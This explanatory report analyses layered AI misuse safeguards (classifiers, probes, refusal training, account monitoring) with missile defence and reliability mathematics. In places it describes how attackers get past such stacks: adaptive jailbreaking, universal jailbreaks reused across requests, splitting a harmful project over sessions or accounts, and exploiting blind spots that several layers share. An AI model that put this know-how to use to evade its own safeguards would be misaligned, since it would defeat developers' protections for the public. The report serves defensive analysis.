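# Layered AI safeguards against persistent attackers, analysed with missile defence mathematics

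## What are layered AI safeguards, and why compare them with missile defence?

Layered AI safeguards are checks that a developer places one after another around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A request for dangerous help has to get past all of them. The most capable models can provide enough information about biology, chemistry and computer security to help someone planning an attack, and no single check stops every request for such help. Here a *layer* is one safeguard, and the *stack* is all the layers around one model.

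Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model. Each layer is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on removing dangerous material from training data, cites Reason's 1990 work for the idea and calls it ubiquitous in safety engineering. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, applies the same reasoning to the model's safeguards, saying that each is imperfect alone but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse.

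How much protection layered safeguards give depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently and how many attempts an attacker can make. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), a policy explainer, supposes five layers that each block 90% of attacks. One attack in ten gets past the first layer, one in a hundred gets past the second, and only 0.001% get past all five. ARI gives this figure "assuming independence", which means that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The figure also applies to a single attempt, and an attacker can make thousands.

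### One request through the stack

Suppose a user asks for help troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. The user could be a virologist doing routine work or someone who hopes to start an outbreak. The example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model and one of the fuller public descriptions of layered safeguards in use. Developers arrange their layers differently, and several layers run at the same time, so the order below is partly for convenience.

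The request first goes through an input filter, a smaller AI model called a classifier that sorts text into categories. The filter can block the request or pass it along for closer inspection. OpenAI starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The virus question plainly does, so a slower and more thorough model checks it too. Input filters process only the user's side of the exchange, so they can't take the main model's answer into account, which matters when the question is vague.

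The next layer is the main model. Developers use feedback from people or other AI systems to train it to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls this training the first line of defence, but adds that it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The model has access to the whole conversation, and it can refuse outright or answer without the dangerous part. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it rates as higher risk.

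If the model starts to answer, an activation probe comes into play. A language model produces its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and for each token the network computes a long list of internal numbers, its activations. A probe is a very simple classifier that works from those numbers instead of from the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the basic form as

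p = σ(w·a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labelled conversations, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. One odd token could set off a false alarm, so during training they average the score over 16 neighbouring tokens. The attraction is price. The main model has already computed the activations, and by their estimate a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. When OpenAI's version raises an alarm, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while a second check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. The company has to train these probes afresh for every model, because activation patterns differ between models.

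Safeguards also check the text of the answer. Some output classifiers look at the answer alone, but an answer can seem harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which assesses the two together as the answer is generated. It made their safeguards about 50% more expensive to run, so they reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens all traffic and escalates only what looks suspicious. In their final system, the first stage is a probe. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and a weighted combination of the two stages' scores decided those cases. At OpenAI, the final check on the virus question is a "safety reasoner", a model that places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk categories. An ordinary user would probably not get the troubleshooting help, but a life-sciences organisation that the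 company has vetted might.

Account monitoring is slower, but it draws on a user's behaviour over time and is the layer that can act against a person as well as a message. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that classifiers working after the event can be more accurate than those in the live path, since nobody is waiting for them to finish. By then, however, the user may already have received the first harmful answer. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, with consequences ranging from extra monitoring to a ban. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks gives a reason for monitoring accounts. A user can split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts, so that a check on any one message finds nothing wrong.

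### What counts as a failure

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. In a July 2026 post proposing a severity scale, Anthropic stresses that jailbreaks vary from tricks that unlock one trivial behaviour to techniques that unlock a wide range of harmful ones. The second kind is a *universal jailbreak*, which works on most or all harmful requests in a domain such as biology.

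Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires success on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain, while the definition that Cunningham and colleagues adopt requires consistent success on a majority of requests. A technique that worked reliably on 60% of requests would therefore meet the second definition but not the first. When a developer announces that testers found no universal jailbreak, the meaning of that claim depends on the definition used.

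The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer under a stated attack and number of attempts. Anthropic reports, in a post on its next generation of classifiers, that the first generation cut this rate from 86% to 4.4%. Results depend on the number of attempts, which is easy to overlook. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the same model scores worse as n grows.

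A *false refusal* is the opposite error, in which the safeguards block a harmless request or the model declines it. Developers accept some of these to make their systems safer. Anthropic's classifiers have what it calls a "safety margin", meaning that they block requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, the company made this margin larger than in any earlier launch. To reduce the disruption, it sends blocked requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that its extra checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. False refusals are hard to count in live use. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of queries, but that figure includes correct refusals as well as false ones.

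### The persistent attacker

These stacks are built to stop people who keep asking. Anthropic expects that someone without expert training who wanted to build a chemical or biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. OpenAI reasons similarly, and worries less about a single response that slips past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help. This helps the defender, since one leaked answer does not give an attacker a weapon, but the defender also faces someone who will keep trying for weeks and can try again after every refusal.

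An attacker can try again within moments for a small fee, at some risk of losing the account. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by automated random search cost about $58 on average for the weakest of four leading models in July 2026, although the search found none for two of the four. Attackers also learn from a refusal that their wording failed, and an *adaptive attacker* changes the next attempt accordingly. Random search doesn't use that information, so its cost doesn't show what a patient adaptive attacker could do.

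### Why missile defence

Military analysts have worked on a similar problem for decades. A missile defence fires interceptors, which are rockets designed to destroy incoming warheads. Because interceptors sometimes miss, the defender fires several at each target and may put a second defensive system behind the first. The opponent chooses how many warheads to launch, where to concentrate them, and how many decoys to send. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) uses these factors to calculate the probability that no warhead will get through.

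The model is useful for AI partly because it can be applied without knowing how well the defences perform. In 1999 nobody could say how well future interceptors would perform, so Wilkening calculated how well they would have to perform to meet a stated goal. Outsiders similarly lack information about layered AI safeguards. OpenAI's published account of its safeguards, for instance, summarises an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. The model also separates a miss by one interceptor from a fault that makes them all fail. For example, adding interceptors doesn't help if the radar never detects the warhead.

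| Missile defence | AI safeguards | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Harmful request | The threat itself; one that gets past every layer is a *leak* |
| Interceptor layer | Safeguard | Stops some threats and misses others |
| Decoy | Harmless look-alike, such as a virologist's question | The defence cannot tell it from a real threat |
| Saturation | Overloaded review | More apparent threats than the defence can handle |
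| Common-mode failure | Shared blind spot | One fault defeats several shots or layers at once |

The comparison between AI safeguards and missile defence is this report's own. Wilkening's paper is only about missiles, and the AI sources do not use its model. Any calculation that applies the missile formulas to AI is therefore an illustration, unless a source supplies it.

The decoy row fits better than one might expect. Wilkening explains that when defenders are unsure what a warhead looks like, they have to set a low threshold for treating an object as one, and then they waste interceptors on decoys. Anthropic's safety margin involves the same trade-off, because it leads to false refusals. The reverse mistake is more dangerous. If defenders take a warhead for a decoy, they don't fire at it, and it gets what Wilkening calls a "free ride".

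AI stacks run the same risk wherever a check that uses little compute decides which requests get one that uses more. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an early version of its defence in which a classifier scored each prompt and applied protection only to those it flagged. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of all the successful attacks. The researchers then removed this selection step and protected every request.

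Shared blind spots are a concern in both fields. Wilkening's formula for layered defences holds only if common-mode failures between layers are negligible, and he concedes that "there are few ways to test this under realistic wartime conditions". AI developers can test for such failures more easily because they can pay people to attack the real system at any time. They also try to prevent shared failures by design. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers in order to "decorrelate" them, so that they fail on different requests, but separate training does not by itself show that this works.

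Missile defence differs from AI safeguards in that an interceptor can be used only once, so much of Wilkening's paper is about how many to buy. Ten warheads with two good decoys each present 30 targets, and every target uses up interceptors. A classifier can block one prompt and still check the next, so an attacker cannot exhaust it. Human reviewers' time can run short, and so, to some extent, can the computing power for slower checks. Saturation therefore applies to those parts of the stack and hardly at all to the rest.

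The other difference favours the attacker, because a jailbreak can be reused and a warhead can't. A jailbreak is usually text, which its finder can use on further questions, sell, or post online, so one success may lead to many leaks before the developer notices. Anthropic ranks publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat its 2025 safeguards had to address, and it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

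## How does missile defence calculate what gets through?

Wilkening's model builds up from a single warhead to a whole attack, using four inputs: how reliably the defence finds and follows a warhead, how often one interceptor hits, how many interceptors the defenders fire at each target, and how many warheads arrive. Wilkening chose a standard of no warheads getting through because the missile defence debate of the 1990s was largely about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and most leaders would not tolerate even one landing on a city.

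### One warhead

The probability that the defence destroys one warhead is

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)^n]

where k is the *single-shot kill probability*, the chance that one interceptor destroys its target, and n is the number of shots. Each shot misses with probability 1 − k. If the shots are independent, they all miss with probability (1 − k)^n, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one hits.

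P(track) covers what has to go right before any interceptor can succeed. Sensors must detect the warhead and follow it precisely, the defence must classify it as a warhead and not a decoy, and shared equipment such as the command system must work. Wilkening multiplies the probabilities of these three conditions. Failing any of them is a common-mode failure, which affects every interceptor at once, so P(track) stands outside the brackets and increasing n does not improve it.

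Suppose P(track) is 0.99, k is 0.7 and the defenders fire four shots. All four miss with probability 0.3^4, or 0.0081, so at least one hits 99.2% of the time. Multiplying by 0.99 gives a K of about 0.982. The remaining 0.018, or 1.8%, is the *leakage*, the chance that the warhead gets through. Tracking failures account for slightly more than half of it, even though a single shot misses 30 times as often as tracking fails.

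Shots aren't always independent. An early shot might knock the warhead onto a new course, or the radar might struggle to guide several interceptors at once. Wilkening's more general formula covers this case by giving each shot its own k, the chance that it hits given that every earlier shot has missed. If the four chances were 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, all four shots would miss 6.3% of the time instead of 0.8%, and K would fall to 0.93. The same definition suits AI safeguards, because a second filter's value depends on how often it catches requests that the first one missed.

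### A whole attack

If the defence has the same probability K of stopping each warhead, and one warhead's fate doesn't affect another's, it stops all W of them with probability K^W. For ten warheads and a K of 0.982, that is about 0.83. The table keeps P(track) at 0.99 and k at 0.7 and changes only the number of shots at each warhead.

| Shots at each warhead | K | Chance of stopping all ten |
|---|---|---|
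| 1 | 0.693 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.990 | 0.90 |

The second and third shots make a large difference. Shots after the fourth add little, because K cannot exceed P(track), which is 0.99 here, and 0.99^10 is only 0.90.

Wilkening uses this ceiling to derive a minimum P(track). For an 80% chance of stopping all ten warheads, P(track) must be at least 0.978, since 0.978^10 is 0.80. Below that value, the defence can't reach 80% even with unlimited shots or perfect interceptors. Even if detection, classification and shared equipment each work 99% of the time, P(track) is 0.99^3, or about 0.970, which is too low.

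Larger attacks require more reliable tracking. With P(track) at 0.99, Wilkening's curves stop at 22 warheads because the 80% target is out of reach for larger attacks. By the same formula, cutting tracking failures to one in a thousand would raise that limit to 223. An attacker who can make ten times as many attempts therefore cancels a tenfold improvement in tracking, which is a concern for anyone defending a system that accepts thousands of requests.

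K^W assumes that tracking fails independently for each warhead. That seems reasonable for a radar that misses the occasional warhead, but a broken command system would probably let all ten through together. If the whole 1% tracking failure rate came from faults of that sort, the chance of stopping all ten would rise from 0.83 to 0.91, but one attack in a hundred would meet no defence at all. The average number of leaks would be about 0.18 per attack in both cases.

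### Allowing a few leaks

Some defenders can live with a leak or two. For them Wilkening uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of exactly x leaks among W warheads:

P(x) = [W! / (x! (W − x)!)] × (1 − K)^x × K^(W − x)

The fraction with factorials counts the ways of choosing which x warheads get through. Adding P(0) through P(L) gives the probability of at most L leaks. In the ten-warhead example, the chance of exactly one leak is about 0.15, and the chance of at most one is nearly 0.99.

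The same defence can look excellent or mediocre depending on the standard used. American planners in the 1990s wanted 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an attack, with four interceptors for each target. Wilkening reads this as a 0.95 chance that no more than one of 20 warheads leaks. A defence just meets that standard if its chance of destroying each warhead, K, is 0.982. Its chance of stopping all 20 is only about 0.69 (Wilkening gives 0.67).

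The right standard for AI depends on the harm. If an attacker needs dozens of answers, as Anthropic expects for biological weapons, the number of leaks measures the danger better than the chance of at least one leak, unless the first leak comes from a universal jailbreak.

### Adding a second layer

A defence with several layers fails only when a warhead gets through all of them. If L1 is the leakage of one layer, L2 that of the next, and so on, then

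K = 1 − L1 × L2 × … × Lm

Wilkening's example has two layers that each stop 97% of warheads. The leakage is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, and the chance of stopping 100 out of 100 warheads is about 91%. With only one such layer, that chance would be less than 5%.

Adding a layer can raise a defence above the limit set by one layer's tracking. In Wilkening's scheme each layer has its own sensors, so a warhead that one radar misses still has to get past another. Extra shots within a layer don't raise that limit, because they all depend on the same tracking. Wilkening calculates that two layers with four shots each can have an even chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100 if each shot's kill probability, k, is about 0.6 and P(track) is about 0.94 in each layer. With the same tracking, a single layer would have a chance of roughly 0.2% even if its interceptors never missed. Multiplying the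 layers' leak probabilities is valid only if the layers share almost no faults.

### Firing together or waiting to look

Defenders can fire their n shots in two ways. In salvo fire, which Wilkening calls barrage, they launch all of them before they know whether any has hit. The launches need not be simultaneous. When the US Missile Defense Agency first tested a salvo with its homeland defence system, the second interceptor left about 50 seconds after the first, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. In shoot-look-shoot, the defenders fire, check the result, and fire again only at targets that survived.

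Looking first saves interceptors. Without decoys, the average number needed is

W × [s + (1 − k)^s × (n − s)]

where s is the number of shots in the opening round. A salvo of four at each of ten warheads uses 40 interceptors. With one opening shot at each and k at 0.7, about three warheads survive to receive three more shots, for an average total of 19. Opening with two shots would use about 22. By Wilkening's calculation, a second opening shot at this k pays off only if the plan calls for more than five shots per warhead.

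Both methods give the same K, because defenders still fire four shots at any warhead that keeps surviving. They could use the interceptors they save for further shots, but the tracking ceiling would again limit what those shots add.

Shoot-look-shoot needs time for a second round, which shrinks the area that one site can protect. Wilkening notes that covering the continental United States this way would typically take four to nine sites, and he concludes that the method probably isn't worth the money for a small national defence. The method also depends on correctly identifying which warheads survived the first round. If the defenders mistake 5% of surviving warheads for destroyed ones and don't fire at them again, the chance of stopping everything in the ten-warhead example drops from 0.83 to 0.72.

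With AI safeguards it is the adaptive attacker who gets to look before firing again.

### Patriot in 1991

Designers in the 1990s hoped for a k of 0.80 to 0.85. Wilkening estimates that the American Patriot batteries that fired at Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had a k between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly lower.

That range is wide because of a long dispute over what counted as a success. Early claims put the interception rate at 96%. After critics challenged this, the US Army lowered its figures to 40% for Scud missiles aimed at Israel and 70% for those fired at Saudi Arabia. It counted any interception that knocked a warhead far enough off course to miss its target. The Army was highly confident in only 25% of cases that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found evidence to support only 9%. These percentages seem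 to be per Scud, not per interceptor, so the true k was lower still wherever a battery fired more than once at the same Scud.

Iraq had not planned any countermeasures, but its missiles were so badly made that they broke up and swerved on the way down, leaving Patriot with an erratic target in a cloud of fragments. In Wilkening's formula, four independent shots with a k of 0.8 hit at least once 99.8% of the time. That falls to 68% at a k of 0.25 and 31% at 0.09.

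### How 57% becomes 97%

The American system for stopping intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has a record from tests. Asia Times cites data from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defence, showing 12 hits in 21 tests between 1999 and 2023. That is 57%. (The article lists only eight misses, so one test is unaccounted for.)

In 2017 President Trump told Fox News that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile "97 percent of the time", and that two would make sure of it. *Missile defense is not as effective as Donald Trump believes* (Nielsen, 2017) quotes the analysts Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang, who think Trump had heard the figure for four interceptors fired at one missile and mistaken it for the figure for each interceptor. If each shot succeeds 57% of the time, four independent shots all miss with probability 0.43^4,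 or 3.4%, so at least one hits about 97% of the time. With two shots the chance of a hit is 82%, and Panda and Narang calculate that it would take six to pass 99%.

Officials had made a similar claim in 2010, when General Patrick O'Reilly, then head of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the chance of stopping one missile from Iran was "well in the high 90s" and would fall only if more than seven came at once. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) infers that the agency planned to fire four of its 30 interceptors at each missile. With four independent shots per missile, k would need to be only about 0.6 for a 97.5% chance of stopping one missile, but about 0.75 for the same chance of stopping all seven.

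Both claims hold only if interceptors fail independently, and the test record doesn't show that they do. Twelve hits in 21 tests could come from interceptors that each fail at random. The same record could also arise if one engagement in ten had a fault that would defeat every interceptor and the other misses were random. A design flaw that appears only in certain conditions could be such a fault. It is even possible that every failure was of this shared kind. The table illustrates what each possibility would mean for a defender who fires more than once.

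| Shots at one missile | All failures independent | 10% chance of a fault that defeats every shot | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 82% | 78% | 57% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% | 57% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 57% |

The columns agree for one shot and differ for any larger number. Tests that fire one interceptor at a time therefore can't be used to tell them apart, and until the salvo test that Wasserbly describes, the system had never fired two at one target. The true answer probably lies between the extremes, but the 57% doesn't show where. AI developers who test each safeguard separately have much the same problem.

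A sample of 21 is also small, so by a standard statistical estimate the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 76%. Even if the shots were fully independent, at least one of four would then hit between 84% and more than 99% of the time. These odds are for stopping a single missile. Panda and Narang also considered 11 North Korean missiles against the 44 interceptors the United States was about to have. They calculated that firing four interceptors at each missile would give a 66% chance of stopping all 11.

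### What the recent wars add

Combat since 2024 has produced far more data than the tests, though governments supply much of it and count in different ways. The most careful estimate is in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025), which examines Iran's two missile attacks on Israel in 2024. It concludes that the defences stopped 80 to 85% of the missiles they engaged. If the defenders fired two interceptors at each missile, k was about 55 to 60%. This matches the American test result, but probably by coincidence, because the systems and targets were different.

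Fetter and Wright also show how the choice of what to count can raise an interception rate. After the April attack, an Israeli military spokesperson said that the defences had intercepted 99% of the drones and missiles. Iran had tried to launch 110 to 130 ballistic missiles, but American officials said that about half failed on their own. Of the 50 to 70 that threatened Israel, nine or ten got through, which gives an interception rate of 80 to 87%. Adding the failed launches and about 220 slow drones, all of which count as stopped, raises the figure to 97%. Including many requests that were never likely to succeed can inflate test results for AI safeguards in the same way.

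In the October attack, at least 32 missiles hit one airbase, Nevatim. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) attributes this to concentrated fire, with more missiles arriving than the defence could engage. Fetter and Wright suspect that the defenders let many of them fall on a sparsely populated base to save interceptors for the cities, and they base their estimate on the Tel Aviv area instead. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. If the defenders chose not to fire, the hits on Nevatim are almost no evidence about k.

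Israel's defence ministry said that it had intercepted 86% of Iran's ballistic missiles during the 12-day war between the two countries in June 2025 (Binnie, *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*). This was the ministry's first precise figure for these defences. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist puts the number of missiles fired at about 550. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts about 500, with 50 to 60 identified impacts, which is broadly consistent with the ministry's figure.

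None of this gives a value for k, because Israel has not said how many interceptors it fired. If the 86% came from one shot at each missile, k was 0.86. With two independent shots at each, k was 0.63, and with three it was 0.48. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites reports that American forces alone used more than 150 interceptors of one type and about 80 of another, so the defenders may well have fired more than one interceptor at many of the missiles.

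The rate also depended on what the attacker could do. Israeli aircraft destroyed launchers throughout the war, and Iran never managed a salvo as large as the one in October 2024. According to JINSA, a Washington think tank, Iran still adapted with more sophisticated strikes and caused more damage. A fixed K can't account for this kind of adaptation.

The highest figures come from the United Arab Emirates, which Iran attacked from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April. On the first day, the country's defence ministry reported 137 ballistic missiles, of which five fell in the sea and the rest were intercepted, according to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*. The National (2026) reports that 205 were detected in the first week, of which 190 were destroyed, 13 fell in the sea and two fell on land. The defences therefore destroyed 93% of the missiles, or 99% excluding those that fell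 in the sea. Fainberg and Fadlon (2026), in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, report an interception rate consistently above 95% over the whole period, with 537 ballistic missiles intercepted, but warn that wartime censorship makes this hard to verify. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* adds that the Gulf states' figures may include interceptions by American forces.

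Even if the 99% is right, Wilkening's standard is hard to meet, because the chance of stopping all 192 missiles at that rate is about one in seven. The Emirates could withstand two conventional warheads, but two nuclear ones would have been a catastrophe. Fetter and Wright also caution that Israel was protecting a small area against missiles without countermeasures, and they expect much lower interception rates against long-range nuclear missiles with countermeasures.

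JINSA (2026) reports that in the same war Iran struck major radars and their links to the interceptor batteries, which eroded detection and warning across the region. Such damage lowers P(track), making every later interception less likely to succeed, however good the interceptors are.

At the low end, Ukraine intercepted 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8%, from September to late November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. The rate in June was 40%, according to a defence ministry figure published by Радіо Свобода, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe.

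The fivefold fall within months probably reflects a shortage of interceptors, rather than each interceptor becoming five times worse. Ukraine says that only the American Patriot system can stop these missiles, and Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) reports that the country has too few batteries to cover its cities and too few interceptors to load them. Russia adds to the strain by mixing ballistic missiles with cruise missiles, drones and decoys. President Zelenskyy said in the autumn that only 12 Patriot interceptors were arriving each month. Twenty-six interceptions in under three months is a respectable result with so small a supply, although Ukraine's existing stocks are unknown. In the model, n was zero for most of the missiles, and k may hardly have changed.

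## How much does a second layer add when failures are correlated?

If two layers each miss 10% of threats and fail independently, together they leak 1%. Layers that tend to miss the same threats leak more. For two layers, a single number, the *failure correlation* ρ (rho), determines how much more.

### The correlation formula

For each harmful request, let b1 be 1 if the first layer misses it and 0 if the layer stops it, and let b2 do the same for the second layer. The averages of b1 and b2 are the two miss rates, p1 and p2. The product b1 × b2 equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the leakage of the pair. Statisticians call the gap between that average and p1 × p2 the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of b1 and b2 gives ρ. For a quantity that is always 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

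leakage = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to AI safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* The first term is the leakage expected if the layers fail independently, and the second is the additional leakage from correlated failures.

| ρ | Leakage if each layer misses 10% | Leakage if each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
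| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the weaker pair of layers leaks 3.7 times as much as it would if their failures were independent, and the stronger pair leaks about 31 times as much. Assuming independence therefore underestimates leakage by a larger factor when the layers are better.

A correlated layer can still be worth having. When both layers miss 10% and ρ is 0.3, the second layer stops 63% of the requests that get past the first. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, a second layer reduces leakage whenever it blocks anything the first admits. But correlation limits the improvement. If two layers have equal miss rates, the second always misses at least a fraction ρ of what reaches it, so at a ρ of 0.3 it can't cut leakage by more than a factor of about 3.3, even if each layer is nearly perfect when tested alone.

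Comparing ρ between pairs of layers can mislead. Suppose one layer misses 10% of requests and the other only 1%. The highest ρ this pair can have is about 0.30, and at that value every request that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one. The weaker layer then adds nothing, whereas in the earlier example a second layer with the same ρ still stopped 63% of the requests the first layer missed.

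The formula also assumes that both layers receive the same input. In a real stack, some layers run in sequence, and a layer that rewrites a prompt changes the next layer's input. To estimate ρ, developers have to send the same requests through both layers, including those the first layer would normally block. A test with 1,000 harmful requests can be enough to detect correlation. If each layer misses 1% of them, the expected number of joint misses is 0.1 if the layers are independent and about three if ρ is 0.3. Three joint misses would be good evidence against independence, though far too few to measure ρ precisely.

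### A share of failures common to every layer

With more than two layers, one correlation between pairs no longer settles the leakage. Reliability engineers, who deal with redundant sensors and safety valves, often use the beta-factor model instead. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits each component's failures into a share β that strikes all the components together and a share 1 − β that strikes each one independently. Applied to m layers that each miss a fraction p of requests, it gives approximately

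leakage = βp + [(1 − β)p]^m

Only the second term shrinks as layers are added. The table uses a p of 10% and a β of 10%.

| Layers | Leakage if independent | Leakage with a 10% common share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

The leakage never falls below 1%, which is β times p. For ARI's five layers, that is a thousand times the leakage expected if they failed independently. A developer with three such layers would gain almost nothing from a fourth. Halving the common share instead would cut leakage from 1.07% to about 0.59%.

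Engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of equipment and staff training. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, goes up to 30% for the worst designs. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary and are unexplained. It is still useful to know what engineers look for, which they call coupling factors, such as a shared design, shared software or shared maintenance staff. For AI safeguards, the equivalents might be shared training examples or a shared written definition of what counts as harmful.

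The model crudely assumes that a common cause always defeats every component. A blind spot shared by three of five layers would count as a total failure, which makes the floor too high. For AI, industrial values of β also make the floor too low, because they mostly describe accidents. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that AI layers face an opponent who is free to look for what they have in common. If 1% of harmful wordings get past every layer, an attacker who finds one will reuse it, so leakage in practice will be well above 1%.

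### Twenty-seven versions of a missile defence program

The beta-factor model takes the share of common failures as given and doesn't explain why layers built by separate teams would fail together. Software engineers once hoped they wouldn't. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams independently write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If different teams make different mistakes, the result should be very reliable software.

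Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. The program was a simple missile defence system that processed simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all under instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. These differed between versions so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared their output with that of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

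Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was correct in 99% of cases. However, two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together in only about 127 cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

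Their counts of joint failures between the two universities show how much the pairs differed. The last column below shows the results of applying the correlation formula to those counts.

| Virginia version | Irvine version | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22 | 11 | 15 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 325 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.3 | 323 | 0.59 |

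Versions 6 and 22 were close to independent. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20 failed in every one of those cases, although its author was a student on the other side of the country. If the two had been layers, adding version 20 behind version 8 would have prevented none of the failures, but adding version 8 behind version 20, which failed 936 times, would have prevented about two-thirds of them.

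The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one version. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, which fits the students' surprisingly similar questionnaire answers about what had given them the most trouble. Another suggestion was that ordinary testing catches unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If that applies to AI safeguards, improving each layer separately could leave the shared blind spots until last, and ρ would rise as the layers got better.

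The programmers in the experiment were students, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment also did not show that redundancy was useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular group's reliability.

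Cost held N-version programming back, because N versions cost roughly N times as much to write as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper, and people are experimenting with multiple versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they could easily share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did.

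### Requests that are hard for every layer

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate development would not be enough. For a given input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on it, if someone picks the program at random from all those that programmers might write. Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so on any one input their failures are independent. Averaged over all the inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

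average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so programs written separately will fail together more often than this, even if the teams never communicate.

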